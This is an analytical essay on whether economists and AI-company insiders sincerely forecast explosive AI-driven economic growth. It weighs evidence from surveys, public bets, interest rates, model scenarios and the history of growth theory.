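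A list experiment could detect a hidden minority more reliably. Researchers would give half of the economists four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half would get the same four and a fifth, such as "growth has at least a 10% chance of passing 20% a year before 2050". If the second group's average count were 0.15 higher, about 15% of economists would accept the fifth statement, though none would have revealed their own view of it. Comparing that figure with the share who accept the statement when asked openly would show how many hide their opinion. The method needs a large sample. If individual counts typically differ from the average by about one, the margin of error would be nearly 50 percentage points with 69 economists and about nine with 2,000.

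On the economics podcast Justified Posteriors, Kevin Bryan of the University of Toronto, who co-wrote the survey paper, described a more informal test. A couple of years earlier, he and a few other economists had visited an AI lab and seen unreleased technology. When the lab's computer scientists asked how much AI would add to productivity in the short run, the economists said 1% a year or less through 2030. They told their hosts that they agreed about the technology, but that bottlenecks, regulation and slow-changing organisations would hold growth back. Economists who hid high forecasts from sceptical colleagues would have had little reason to do so at the lab, where a low forecast was unwelcome. This account is one participant's memory of a small group.

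Bryan also changes his emphasis to suit his listeners. He tells policymakers that AI will be more capable than whatever they are imagining, and tells Californians that they "wildly underrate" the obstacles to adoption. The two messages are compatible, but someone who heard only one could take him for a believer or a sceptic. Likewise, the tenured professors who, according to Joel Becker, privately agree that AI is urgent could have honestly forecast modest growth.

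AI insiders face the opposite suspicion, that they predict a boom in public but privately expect something more ordinary. In August 2026 Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff, and the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Staff expected that AI could do 75% of their own work by then, while American workers expected 28%.

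Anthropic's researchers calculated that the public's median answers implied 5.4% growth in 2030 and the staff's implied 17.1%, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* ("Anthropic's internal survey"). The staff figure is higher than the 15.4% in the scenario that the company's economists call extreme.

However, Anthropic calculated the 17.1% from its staff's answers about tasks and adoption, and did not ask them for a growth rate. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly about growth, their median forecast for the late 2020s was 2.4%, less than half of the 5.4% that Anthropic derived from the public's answers. The surveys took place months apart and cover slightly different periods, but the gap suggests that Anthropic's staff might also give a much lower figure if asked about GDP. Staff with doubts may also have kept quiet because their employer was asking.

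Anthropic staff and the public gave similar assessments of current AI, which makes mere salesmanship less likely, since a salesperson would be tempted to exaggerate what the product can do now. About a quarter of each group thought that current AI could design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a skilled professional, according to TecnoAndroid's Italian-language report *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. But nine in ten staff expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public.

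Anthropic's hiring also fits what its staff say. NDTV reports that the share of junior people among the company's technical hires has fallen sharply as AI agents take on more of the work, though 95% of staff still think the company will employ more people within a year. These answers support the view that insiders sincerely expect AI to do most of their work, but they are weaker evidence that insiders expect the whole economy to grow by 15%.

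### Bets

A bet makes a false forecast expensive. The best-documented bet on explosive growth is the one that Ben Moll proposed in August 2026, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out its terms. It consists of three separate bets between pairs of people:

| Wins if growth explodes | Stake | Wins if it does not | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will MacAskill | $10,000 | Ben Moll | $40,000 |
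| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. If official statistics ever include AI systems in the population, the parties will still divide GDP by the number of humans. The stakes rise with consumer prices. Moll later had $80,000 at risk against $20,000, which is consistent with a second bet of the same size, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

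MacAskill and Moll accepted a bet that breaks even at a 20% chance of a boom, which indicates that MacAskill thinks the chance is higher and Moll thinks it is lower. The bet doesn't show how much higher or lower, so Moll's private estimate could be 1% or 15%.

Even the 20% is approximate, because a dollar may be worth less to people after a boom has made them richer. If the boom doubled everyone's income and an extra dollar then mattered half as much, the $40,000 would be worth only $20,000 in today's terms, and the break-even chance would rise to a third. The bet's terms limit this problem because the parties settle as soon as a qualifying quarter appears. If incomes had risen by only 15% at that point, the break-even chance would be about 22%. MacAskill's case is different because his winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

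*A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, repeats its writer's quip that a bet is "a tax on bullshit", but concludes that neither side is bluffing and sides with Moll. The five people who signed the bet do seem to believe what they say, but they don't include Amodei, Aschenbrenner or Douglas, the insiders with the best-known high forecasts.

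Bets are much worse at revealing people who hide their views. An economist who publicly stakes $10,000 on explosive growth risks the same damage to their reputation among colleagues as one who publicly forecasts it, and could also lose the money. Well-known economists would therefore be absent from the fast-growth side, as they are, whether they privately doubt a boom or are afraid to predict one.

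Refusing to bet doesn't show that someone is insincere either. A sceptic who puts the chance of a boom at 2.5%, as the superforecasters did for the whole period to 2100, would expect to gain about 88 cents by early 2034 for every $4 at risk. If she had to lock the $4 away until then, that gain would come to about 2.7% a year above inflation, little more than a safe government bond pays. Moll and the others avoided this problem by not setting money aside. They rely on each other's honour and reputations, which works among public figures but would be risky between strangers.

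In an earlier wager, for even less money, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon bet $400 on productivity growth. Brynjolfsson expects AI to raise productivity strongly, while Gordon says it won't be a revolution. Brynjolfsson called the wager "more of a reputational bet" in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). The bet is good evidence that both men mean what they say, because each has attached his name to a result that others can check. But Brynjolfsson could win with an ordinary productivity boom, so the bet isn't evidence about explosive growth.

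People who expect AI to transform research face similar challenges. In the forum post *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research*, a critic responds to an argument that the number of AI researchers could grow 25-fold every year, or 95-trillion-fold in a decade. The critic asks for the other side's minimum probability that GDP will grow more than 10% in 2029, and offers to bet. The question is useful even if nobody takes the bet, because answering it turns a claim about research into a forecast for the economy in a particular year.

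### What interest rates would show

People can also act on a forecast through their savings, which an economist can do without anyone's approval. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would already be high. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and would rather spend now, so borrowers would have to offer high rates to persuade them to lend.

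A standard formula in economics expresses this:

real interest rate = time preference + (growth of consumption ÷ willingness to shift consumption over time)

Time preference is how much people prefer spending now simply because it is sooner. The second number measures how readily they postpone spending in return for interest. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, uses a time preference of about 1% and a willingness of 1, with growth of 1.8% before transformative AI and 30% afterwards. The formula then gives:

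ordinary growth: 1% + 1.8% ÷ 1 = 2.8%

explosive growth: 1% + 30% ÷ 1 = 31%

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also consider the possibility that AI kills everyone. Expecting this would raise interest rates too, since people have little reason to save if they may not live to spend the money. High rates could therefore mean that investors expect either explosive growth or extinction, while low rates are evidence that they expect neither.

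In 2025 inflation-protected US government bonds paid roughly 2% a year above inflation over ten years and about 2.5% over thirty. These yields are close to what the formula predicts without a boom and far below 31%. Investors as a group were not convinced that explosive growth was coming.

It is harder to say whether they thought it possible. Suppose that a boom would make people ten times richer in 15 years than they would otherwise be, and that an extra dollar would then matter a tenth as much to them. If the chance of the boom is 20%, a bond that pays out in 15 years is worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 of what it would otherwise be worth. The lower price adds 1.3 percentage points to the bond's annual interest rate.

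| Chance of the boom | Rise in the 15-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 points |
| 20% | 1.3 points |
| 50% | 4.0 points |
| 100% | 15.4 points |

Real interest rates often move by a full percentage point for reasons unrelated to AI, including central bank policy and government borrowing. The effect of a 5% chance of explosive growth would be undetectable, and the effect of a 20% chance would be easy to mistake for something else. Rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't share the most confident insiders' forecasts, but not that investors think a boom is impossible.

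Models differ on how much interest rates should rise even when a boom is certain. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, output grows by 15.4% a year, but the net return on capital rises only from 6.5% to 8.3%. If spending grew that fast, the formula above would give an interest rate of about 16%. The results differ because Korinek and colleagues assume a fixed relationship between the return on capital and the amount people supply, and don't model decisions about saving. If their assumption is closer to the truth, bond prices might barely react even a few years before a boom.

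In Maresca's own model, by contrast, the richest households gain control of most of the AI labour when AI replaces workers. Households therefore rush to build up wealth beforehand, even if it earns a poor return. Anyone who buys bonds instead of capital gives up a claim on the future AI workforce, so bonds have to pay more to attract buyers. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. These results use AI forecasts from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and from the forecasting site Metaculus, and Maresca concedes that ordinary households probably don't share them. Actual rates are far below 10%, so either most savers don't expect AI to replace workers soon or they don't expect wealth to decide who controls it.

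Philip Trammell raises a different difficulty in *Economics of AI*, an Epoch AI interview. Economists usually assume that people value extra spending less as they get richer. But new products can change how wealth affects people's tradeoffs, such as how much spending they will give up for safety. If AI brings products that people badly want and can't buy today, such as cures for ageing, people might save more to afford them, and interest rates would rise less than the formula suggests.

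Interest rates are weak evidence of what economists believe, because economists own so few of the world's bonds that rates would hardly change if every economics professor privately expected a boom. Pension funds and banks affect rates far more, and few of them have a firm view on transformative AI. Technology firms' spending suggests more optimism, because Wachter and Wachter can justify it only with a substantial chance of a productivity boom. Bond investors and technology executives may simply disagree, as economists and insiders do.

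Insiders who hold shares in the companies they work for have made a financial bet of their own. The bet shows that they expect AI to be valuable, but not that they expect explosive growth, because an AI company could make its owners rich in an economy growing at 4%.

### Why insiders' forecasts run high

AI companies have a financial reason to forecast rapid growth, because they need investors to believe that their products will be worth enormous sums. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an article in the newsletter Klement on Investing, suggests that "talking your own book", investors' slang for praising what one already owns, partly explains why the AI experts in Karger and colleagues' survey forecast more growth than the economists. But about half of those experts worked at think tanks, not AI companies. The general public, who have no AI products to sell, also forecast more growth than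 the economists did under rapid AI progress.

Insiders also make predictions that are awkward for business. Amodei has suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20% within five years, and IT之家 reports that most of Anthropic's staff expect unemployment to pass 12% by 2030. A company that wanted only to reassure customers and politicians wouldn't say this. But a warning that a product could put millions out of work also implies that the product is very powerful, so these predictions could still have a commercial motive.

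Moll thinks that insiders sincerely extrapolate from their own industry to the whole economy. In *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan 2026), he compares this to Germany's gas crisis of 2022, when executives in industries that relied on Russian gas warned that losing it would be ruinous for the country. Moll was among the economists who predicted a much smaller loss, and Germany got through the winter without the collapse the executives had feared. They knew their own factories but underestimated how easily the rest of the economy would adjust.

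The comparison is plausible, though Moll has picked a case in which he was right. Its relevance depends on how unusual AI companies are. In an internal Anthropic survey, engineers and researchers said they used the company's AI model, Claude, for 60% of their work and believed it made them 50% more productive. Much of that work is programming, which may be the work current AI helps with most. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Nolan that, apart from coding agents, AI labs had not yet built anything that meaningfully raised the productivity of most office workers.

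Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, draws the opposite conclusion from the same surroundings. He says the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so its experience may show what will happen elsewhere. In August 2026, 59% of Anthropic's staff said that AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. The national figure should be near 59% by early 2028 if McCrory is right, but will rise more slowly if Moll is. Moll's reason is that hospitals, builders and law firms don't work like software companies.

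The staff survey gives some idea of how much experience matters. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected it to master at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never used it and 96% of Anthropic's staff. American workers on average expected AI to be able to do 28% of their own jobs. The figure was 40% for those in computing, engineering and science who used AI regularly, and 75% for Anthropic's staff. A technical job and regular use therefore account for about a quarter of the gap between the average worker and Anthropic's staff.

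Staff also have larger budgets for AI tools and early access to new models, which might explain more of it. TecnoAndroid doubts this, reasoning that people with privileged access would also rate today's AI more highly, and Anthropic's staff don't. But staff have watched several generations of models improve and seen more of the steps than ordinary users, so they may have learned more about the speed of progress than about the current level.

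The rest of the gap may come from selection. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to apply to an AI company, and those who stop believing it are more likely to leave. Selection makes staff more sincere, if anything, but if 1,334 people joined a company because they already held an opinion, their still holding it adds little evidence that it is true. Anthropic could learn more by asking recruits the same questions in their first week and again two years later. If their forecasts started high, selection would be the main reason, and if they rose over time, experience or company culture would be.

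### Anthropic's scenarios and its executives' statements

Anthropic publishes both economic research and its leaders' predictions, so readers can compare the two. Korinek and colleagues describe three scenarios, and only the extreme one has double-digit growth.

Amodei's forecast is usually quoted as growth of 10 to 15%, which matches the extreme scenario, but he was less definite than that. *Umělá inteligence nastupuje, ale k 15procentnímu růstu má daleko*, an article in the Czech newspaper e15, quotes him as saying "five, ten, fifteen" and adding that there was no scientific way to calculate such numbers. So his range runs from the substantial scenario, with growth of 5.4%, to the extreme one.

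Jack Clark's statements are harder to reconcile. In September 2026 he told NPR that AI itself would keep improving very fast but would spread through the economy "more slowly" than most people assume. A month later, Financial Express reports, he described a $44 trillion economy to the IMF and World Bank meetings, on the condition that AI spread through the economy in the coming year. He admitted that the figure sounded far-fetched. He may have been sincere both times, but his earlier remark makes the condition unlikely, and an audience of finance ministers would probably remember the figure without the condition.

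Anthropic's economists have been more cautious than its executives. Korinek told Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026) that if AI "can do amazing things but nobody uses it", it will have no economic impact. The economists' model also leaves out much of what insiders expect to cause explosive growth, including advances in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation. A team that wanted the highest possible number would have included both. The model does include automated research, but this adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario.

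According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the company asked outside economists, including Acemoglu, Moll and Cunningham, to comment on a draft. Some thought the extreme scenario was better understood as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data, and more than one suggested the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Anthropic published these criticisms and did not ask the reviewers to endorse its conclusions.

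The model also omits factors that would lower its estimate of AI's effect on GDP. As Nolan points out, it calculates GDP from what the economy can produce, without accounting for whether anyone can afford to buy it. In the extreme scenario, 11.9% of workers are unemployed, which would normally reduce spending and output.

### Economists who work for AI companies

In June 2026, The Economist's *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists* ranked economists who take AI especially seriously ("AI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AI will change everything). It observed that most academic economists seem "oddly uninterested" in studying the technology, and that the centre of the field is moving away from universities. Most of the economists it considered work outside academia.

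Some economists now work for AI companies. Korinek, who studied the subject for about a decade as an academic, is Anthropic's head of transformative AI economic studies. According to the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), Alex Imas is director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind and a professor at the University of Chicago, and Trammell is head of economics at Epoch AI and a research scholar at Stanford.

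Economists who leave a university may be freer to say unpopular things. At a lab or research institute, they don't need one of the five leading journals to accept a paper on explosive growth, and their colleagues won't find the subject strange. But their new employer has a lot of money at stake. If low forecasts became embarrassing at AI companies, working there would distort economists' opinions as much as working at a university did, but toward high forecasts.

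So far the published forecasts don't follow employers' interests very closely. Imas works for Google DeepMind, but his essay with Moll argues that double-digit growth is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. McCrory's estimate of what AI will add to productivity growth is close to Goldman Sachs's. Charles Jones co-wrote Anthropic's scenarios but expects only modest effects for a decade or two. Korinek's best-known high figure, 18% growth under full automation, comes from a 2024 paper he wrote with Donghyun Suh before he joined Anthropic, so his salary there can't explain it.

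These are only a few cases, and a company can influence research without changing anyone's forecast. It can hire economists whose questions it likes, decide which results to publicise, and let unwelcome projects run out of time. For example, the one famous number from Anthropic's three scenarios, $44 trillion, comes from the least typical of them.

Economists who are not on a payroll can also have financial ties. Bryan has written tests of AI ability for one of the big labs and runs a company that sells AI teaching tools. Anthropic says it will use its model to guide which research it funds and which policies it proposes. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published Davidson's report on explosive growth, funded the survey by Karger and colleagues. The survey found that most economists did not expect explosive growth, which is some reassurance that the grant did not sway the results. Funders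 have more influence over which questions economists study than over the answers, and the survey might not have happened without Open Philanthropy's money.

The field is also small enough that the same people appear on several sides. Halperin co-wrote both the survey and the argument about interest rates, and Trammell also co-wrote the survey. Halperin, Trammell and Mazlish commented on Maresca's paper. Moll commented on a draft of Anthropic's scenarios and has bet against growth as fast as in the extreme one. This contact makes it harder for anyone to hide an inconvenient argument, but it also means that when several of these papers agree, they represent fewer independent opinions than there are papers.

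The clearest test of whether a job at an AI company changes an economist's views would be to compare their forecasts from before and after they took it. AI companies could make this easy by recording each economist's growth forecast on the day they start work and publishing it alongside their later ones.

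## How the subject entered mainstream economics

Economists have discussed machines that could replace workers since at least 1821, when David Ricardo took up the question. Almost none tried to work out how such machines would affect the growth rate until the late 1990s. Since then the subject has moved from internet mailing lists to a statement signed by 16 Nobel laureates. Economists took up the question of what very capable AI would do to the economy, but few adopted the forecast of explosive growth.

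### Early forecasts

In September 1998 Robin Hanson, then on a health policy fellowship at the University of California, Berkeley, told a mailing list that he had modelled an economy with machines able to replace people. In that message, Hanson's *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), he wrote that growth could easily become ten times faster. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, sets out the model. Its exponents are 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for ordinary capital and 0.02 for computers. General technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7% a year. Growth is then:

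people do the jobs: (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3%

machines can do them too: (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45%

The contribution from labour's exponent of 0.25 depends on population growth in the first line and on how fast computers get cheaper in the second. At 45% growth, the economy doubles every 18 months. If people kept jobs that only humans could do, and those jobs accounted for a fifth of labour's original exponent, the economy would still double every 27 months.

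Hanson expected some readers to dismiss explosive growth, so he chose cautious assumptions. He also cited his own projection from historical growth. Its median forecast was that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, though he called the projection very uncertain. World growth is still about 3% a year.

The economist Arnold Kling came to the subject through the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected computers to supply over 99% of the intelligence on earth within a century. Kling (2000), in *Autoregressive Models*, compared this prediction with the 1970s forecast that the world would run out of resources and its economy collapse. He recalled that economists had disbelieved that forecast too but could not prove it wrong. He suspected that people could not absorb new technology fast enough, which he called "adoption drag or cultural friction".

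Five years later Kling (2005), in *Kurzweilomics*, worked out what Kurzweil's ideas would mean for growth. If productivity growth doubled every decade, it would go from 3.5% a year to 7% by 2015 and 14% by 2025. Output per person would rise more than sevenfold in 20 years, and the national debt would be a "molehill" by comparison. Kling hoped this would happen, but he didn't want the government to borrow as if it would. When he posted about the essay on Econlib (2005), one reader told him he was embarrassing himself by taking the theory seriously. Another, Barkley Rosser, noted that the number of patents had been accelerating for decades, but productivity growth had hardly changed.

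Rosser was right about the next 20 years. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) puts American output per person at about $44,000 in 2005 and $70,000 now, a 1.6-fold rise. The second figure seems to use later prices, so the true rise is probably smaller. The foundation adds that Kling is still ambivalent about whether AGI is coming.

Some economists mocked Kurzweil but took part of his argument seriously. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin complained about the "high nonsense to signal ratio" of Kurzweil's book, then asked whether people would spend more or less of their income on computing as it got cheaper. If they spent less, computing would eventually add almost nothing to growth. If they spent more, a rising share of the economy would improve as fast as computers do. Growth would stay near 3%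 only if the share of income spent on computing barely changed. Quiggin did not know how likely the fast case was, but pointed out that even a small probability would raise the average forecast a lot. Economists still argue about both points.

### Nordhaus looks for signs of a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity* (Nordhaus 2021), William Nordhaus of Yale asked whether existing data showed a singularity approaching. He had circulated the paper by 2015, before he won a Nobel Prize for his work on climate change and growth, and one of the American Economic Association's journals later published it.

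Hanson described Nordhaus's test in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. In a typical simulation, the number of workers stays constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25, so one replaces the other fairly easily. Capital's share of income slowly rises and growth accelerates, even though innovation does not speed up. An economy on this path should show signs of it long before growth takes off. Nordhaus listed six signs, and the data contradicted four of them. The two that matched implied that growth would take a century or more to exceed 20% a year.

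Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Hanson, whose own model had predicted a rapid transition, said the paper set "a good standard for future efforts" and asked readers for a simple model that fitted the data better. Nordhaus's test detects a gradual approach well but would miss a sudden one. His data also predate AI that could write software or prove theorems.

### AI in growth theory

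In September 2017 the NBER, the American network of academic economists, held its first conference on the economics of AI. Cowen (2017), who commented on a paper by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, reported that "many luminaries were present".

The conference gave growth theorists a standard way to think about AI. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat it as the latest stage of an automation process that has run for at least 200 years, from the spinning jenny to the computer chip. They cite Kurzweil and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and ask under what conditions AI could cause a singularity and whether those conditions are plausible. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The economy approaches full automation, but growth stays steady and workers still receive about two-thirds of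 income, because the few tasks they do are essential and expensive. Such tasks can also prevent explosive growth when AI does research. In an appendix, they show that AI could even slow or end growth if it made rivals' inventions easier to steal and so discouraged people from inventing.

Treating AI as one more kind of automation let economists study extreme outcomes with familiar equations and historical data. But it also assumes a continuity with the past that people who expect explosive growth dispute. Economists who took up the subject this way therefore started from a model in which ordinary growth was easy to explain.

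### The research agenda and the 2025 workshop

Progress in AI made the question more pressing. In 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus was that a general AI system would arrive in 2062. By 2022 the median was 2042, and by late 2024 it was 2032. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) used these figures in *The Economics of Transformative AI* to argue that economists could not wait until the technology was finished. Their draft followed a workshop at Asilomar, California, in March 2024. It lists growth of 30% a year as one possible sign that transformative AI has arrived. Another is AI that can do everything a remote worker can. The first of the paper's 16 questions is how such AI would change growth, and most of the others concern jobs, power, information and well-being.

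In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, published in the NBER's magazine, Korinek (2024) argued that although predictions about AI were profoundly uncertain, the possible consequences were so large that economists had to analyse them. An economist can accept this argument while thinking explosive growth unlikely. Korinek also warned his colleagues that they might have only "a handful of research projects left" before machines wrote better economics papers than they did.

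In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) set out nine "Grand Challenges", adding the transition to transformative AI to the draft's main topics. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the opening, where they include economists' own models among the things "struggling to keep pace" with AI. In 2026 the agenda appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine.

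The same three economists organised an NBER workshop at Stanford on 18 and 19 September 2025. Microsoft and the Sloan Foundation paid for it, according to the NBER programme. According to *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, Brynjolfsson asked the participants to "suspend disbelief" and assume AI systems like Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of systems as able as the best human minds and much faster. Each author had to work out what this would mean for one area of economics.

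This instruction removed much of the risk to anyone's reputation, because a professor who writes about taxation after AGI at the organisers' request has not predicted AGI. It may have drawn in economists who would never have raised the subject themselves, but it also means that their papers are weak evidence of what they expect.

Not everyone who assumed very capable AI expected explosive growth. Benjamin Jones argued that physical experiments, regulators and slow adoption would limit innovation even if intelligence were unlimited. Other authors wrote about monopoly, tax, job losses and how people would find meaning without work. The conference book contains sixteen papers. Its editors say it offers frameworks for policy but no recommendations, in line with NBER rules.

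### "We Must Act Now"

The public statement followed ten months later. Three of its four organisers had also organised the workshop, and the fourth was Tom Cunningham. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release of 13 July, *We Must Act Now* (2026), announced more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. Within days nearly 2,000 people had signed, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*.

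The signatories ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right, and included former officials such as Jason Furman. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn* also lists Ben Bernanke and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize, signed too, although, as The Next Web points out, both had long played down fears about AI and jobs.

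The statement is only 88 words long, and every prediction in it is hedged:

| What the signatories wrote | What it commits them to |
|---|---|
| AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" | A chance of great progress by 2036, of any size above zero |
| This "could drive an unprecedented transformation", larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution | A possibility, with no date, probability or growth rate |
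| It "could bring risks", such as large-scale job losses, and "major gains in living standards" | Both outcomes are possible, and neither need be likely |
| Economists, policymakers and technology leaders "must act now" to understand AI and steer it towards complementing people | Research and some kind of policy, which the statement does not name |

If the second claim refers to living standards, it implies very fast growth. Korinek estimates that living standards in rich countries have risen about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution, which is growth of 1.2% a year over 250 years. The same gain would require growth of about 6% a year over 50 years, or about 16% a year over 20 years. The economists could have read the claim differently, since changes in who works and who owns what can also transform an economy.

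However they read it, the word "could" allows almost anyone to sign. For example, an economist who sees a 5% chance of 16% growth and otherwise expects 2.3% could sign, even though their average forecast is about 3%.

Acemoglu signed although his own paper estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by only about 0.66% over a decade. Cowen, who also signed, had argued in 2025 that AI's effects would arrive relatively slowly. The signatures are therefore not evidence of support for forecasts of explosive growth.

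### The statement's critics

The best-known critic, John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution, thought the statement was alarmist about policy. He accepted that AI might have big effects and carry risks, but replied "You must be kidding" to the idea that policymakers should act before they knew what they were doing. He was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine, and said that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. His warning applies to building new institutions now, but much less to studying the economics first, which the signatories also want. Governments eventually regulated steam boilers after many had exploded, so either side could use that example.

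Others found the statement too vague. The Next Web complains that it contains no numbers, bills or named institutions, and The Decoder stresses that its language is conditional throughout. Axios thinks the organisers won such broad agreement by keeping it short and vague.

The vagueness also hides a disagreement about what steering means. Acemoglu said on social media that the pursuit of AGI is "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work", and that steering AI must therefore come first. Clark signed the same sentence, though his company is trying to build such AI. The two would probably not agree on any specific AGI policy.

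Even the call for more research will be hard to meet. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, did not sign the statement. A week before it appeared, he compared five measures of how exposed jobs are to AI. Lichtenberg reports that the measures differed most for the jobs that seem most at risk, such as telemarketing and tax preparation.

### Hidden views or changed minds

Brynjolfsson told the New York Times that there had been "a notable change in the profession". A change in what economists say in public could have more than one cause.

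One possible explanation is a preference cascade, a rapid shift in publicly expressed opinion that occurs when people who hid a view see others voice it. Timur Kuran used the idea to explain why the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised almost everyone. Suppose ten economists all privately think their profession should drop other work for AI. The first will say so whatever happens, the second once one colleague has spoken, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten soon speak. If the second economist is slightly more timid and waits for two colleagues, the first speaks alone and the other nine stay silent, even though all ten hold the same private views as before.

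The other possible cause is that economists saw AI improve and changed their minds. The two explanations predict different things:

| | Economists had hidden their views | Economists changed their minds |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks first | People with secure jobs or little to lose | People who follow AI most closely |
| Anonymous forecasts | Already high, and they stay the same | Rise along with public ones |
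| Timing | Soon after eminent colleagues speak | Soon after striking AI results |
| How people explain it | They have thought so for years | They used to doubt it |

The evidence in the first row is inconclusive. Nobel laureates have little to lose, and they were prominent among the first signatories. But the organisers also follow AI closely. Korinek is on leave at Anthropic, and Cunningham worked at OpenAI before joining METR. The tenfold jump in signatures looks like a cascade, but it may only reflect publicity, since many people could not have signed before they heard of the statement.

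The anonymous forecasts are more informative. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's February 2026 panel gave rapid AI progress twice the probability that economists in the main survey did, but forecast almost the same growth. A cascade would not raise private estimates, so the higher probability suggests that economists changed their minds about AI, though the two surveys questioned different people. Neither survey shows a large group of economists hiding a belief in explosive growth, so any cascade must have been about something else, such as how urgently the profession should study AI. The best evidence for such a cascade is Joel Becker's account of professors who privately agree with Cunningham about that urgency.

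Some people explained the survey's modest growth forecasts by saying that AGI might either raise GDP or destroy it. Cunningham argues that if the respondents believed this, their ranges should be much wider under rapid progress. But their pessimistic figures for growth are higher in that scenario than in their overall forecasts, so they appear to think that rapid progress would help the economy, though not by much.

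The timing fits fairly well with the idea that economists changed their minds. Economists organised the Asilomar workshop after the Metaculus dates moved forward by decades, and The Next Web reports that recent breakthroughs had rattled Acemoglu before he signed. But an AI breakthrough could also prompt people to voice a view they already held, so we can't tell from timing alone which explanation is right.

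Acemoglu says his views have partly changed. He told the New York Times that if AI did to office work what robots did to factories, only faster, it "would be really disruptive". He is more worried about jobs than before, but he remains doubtful about the speed of AI progress, and there is no sign that he has raised his growth forecast. He already supported steering technology to help workers, so he could endorse the last sentence of the statement without changing his mind.

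Cunningham's change went further. In his draft essay on taking AGI literally, he writes that he had read the arguments but had not absorbed them. This fits neither explanation well, because he does not describe hiding a belief or being convinced by a new result.

Cunningham now finds a simple calculation convincing. Suppose that by about 2030 there are 100 million AI workers, each able to do anything a person can, and that their number doubles every year. The economy's potential output would soon double every year too. Slow adoption would do little to prevent rapid growth, even if it took 20 years to close half the gap between actual and potential output. After five years, potential output would be 32 times its starting level, and closing 3.5% of the gap, roughly one year's progress at that pace, would add more than the whole original economy. The calculation assumes that each advanced AI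 chip is a complete worker, with a robot body whenever the job needs one. Cunningham defines AGI to include such robots, so his critics can accept the calculation and still doubt that its premise will hold by 2030.

The essay also suggests why an economist might put off thinking the question through. Cunningham feels odd writing it, because he expects his economist friends to ask why he is wasting his time on ideas "so obviously wrong", and his friends in AI to ask why he bothers with ideas so obviously right.
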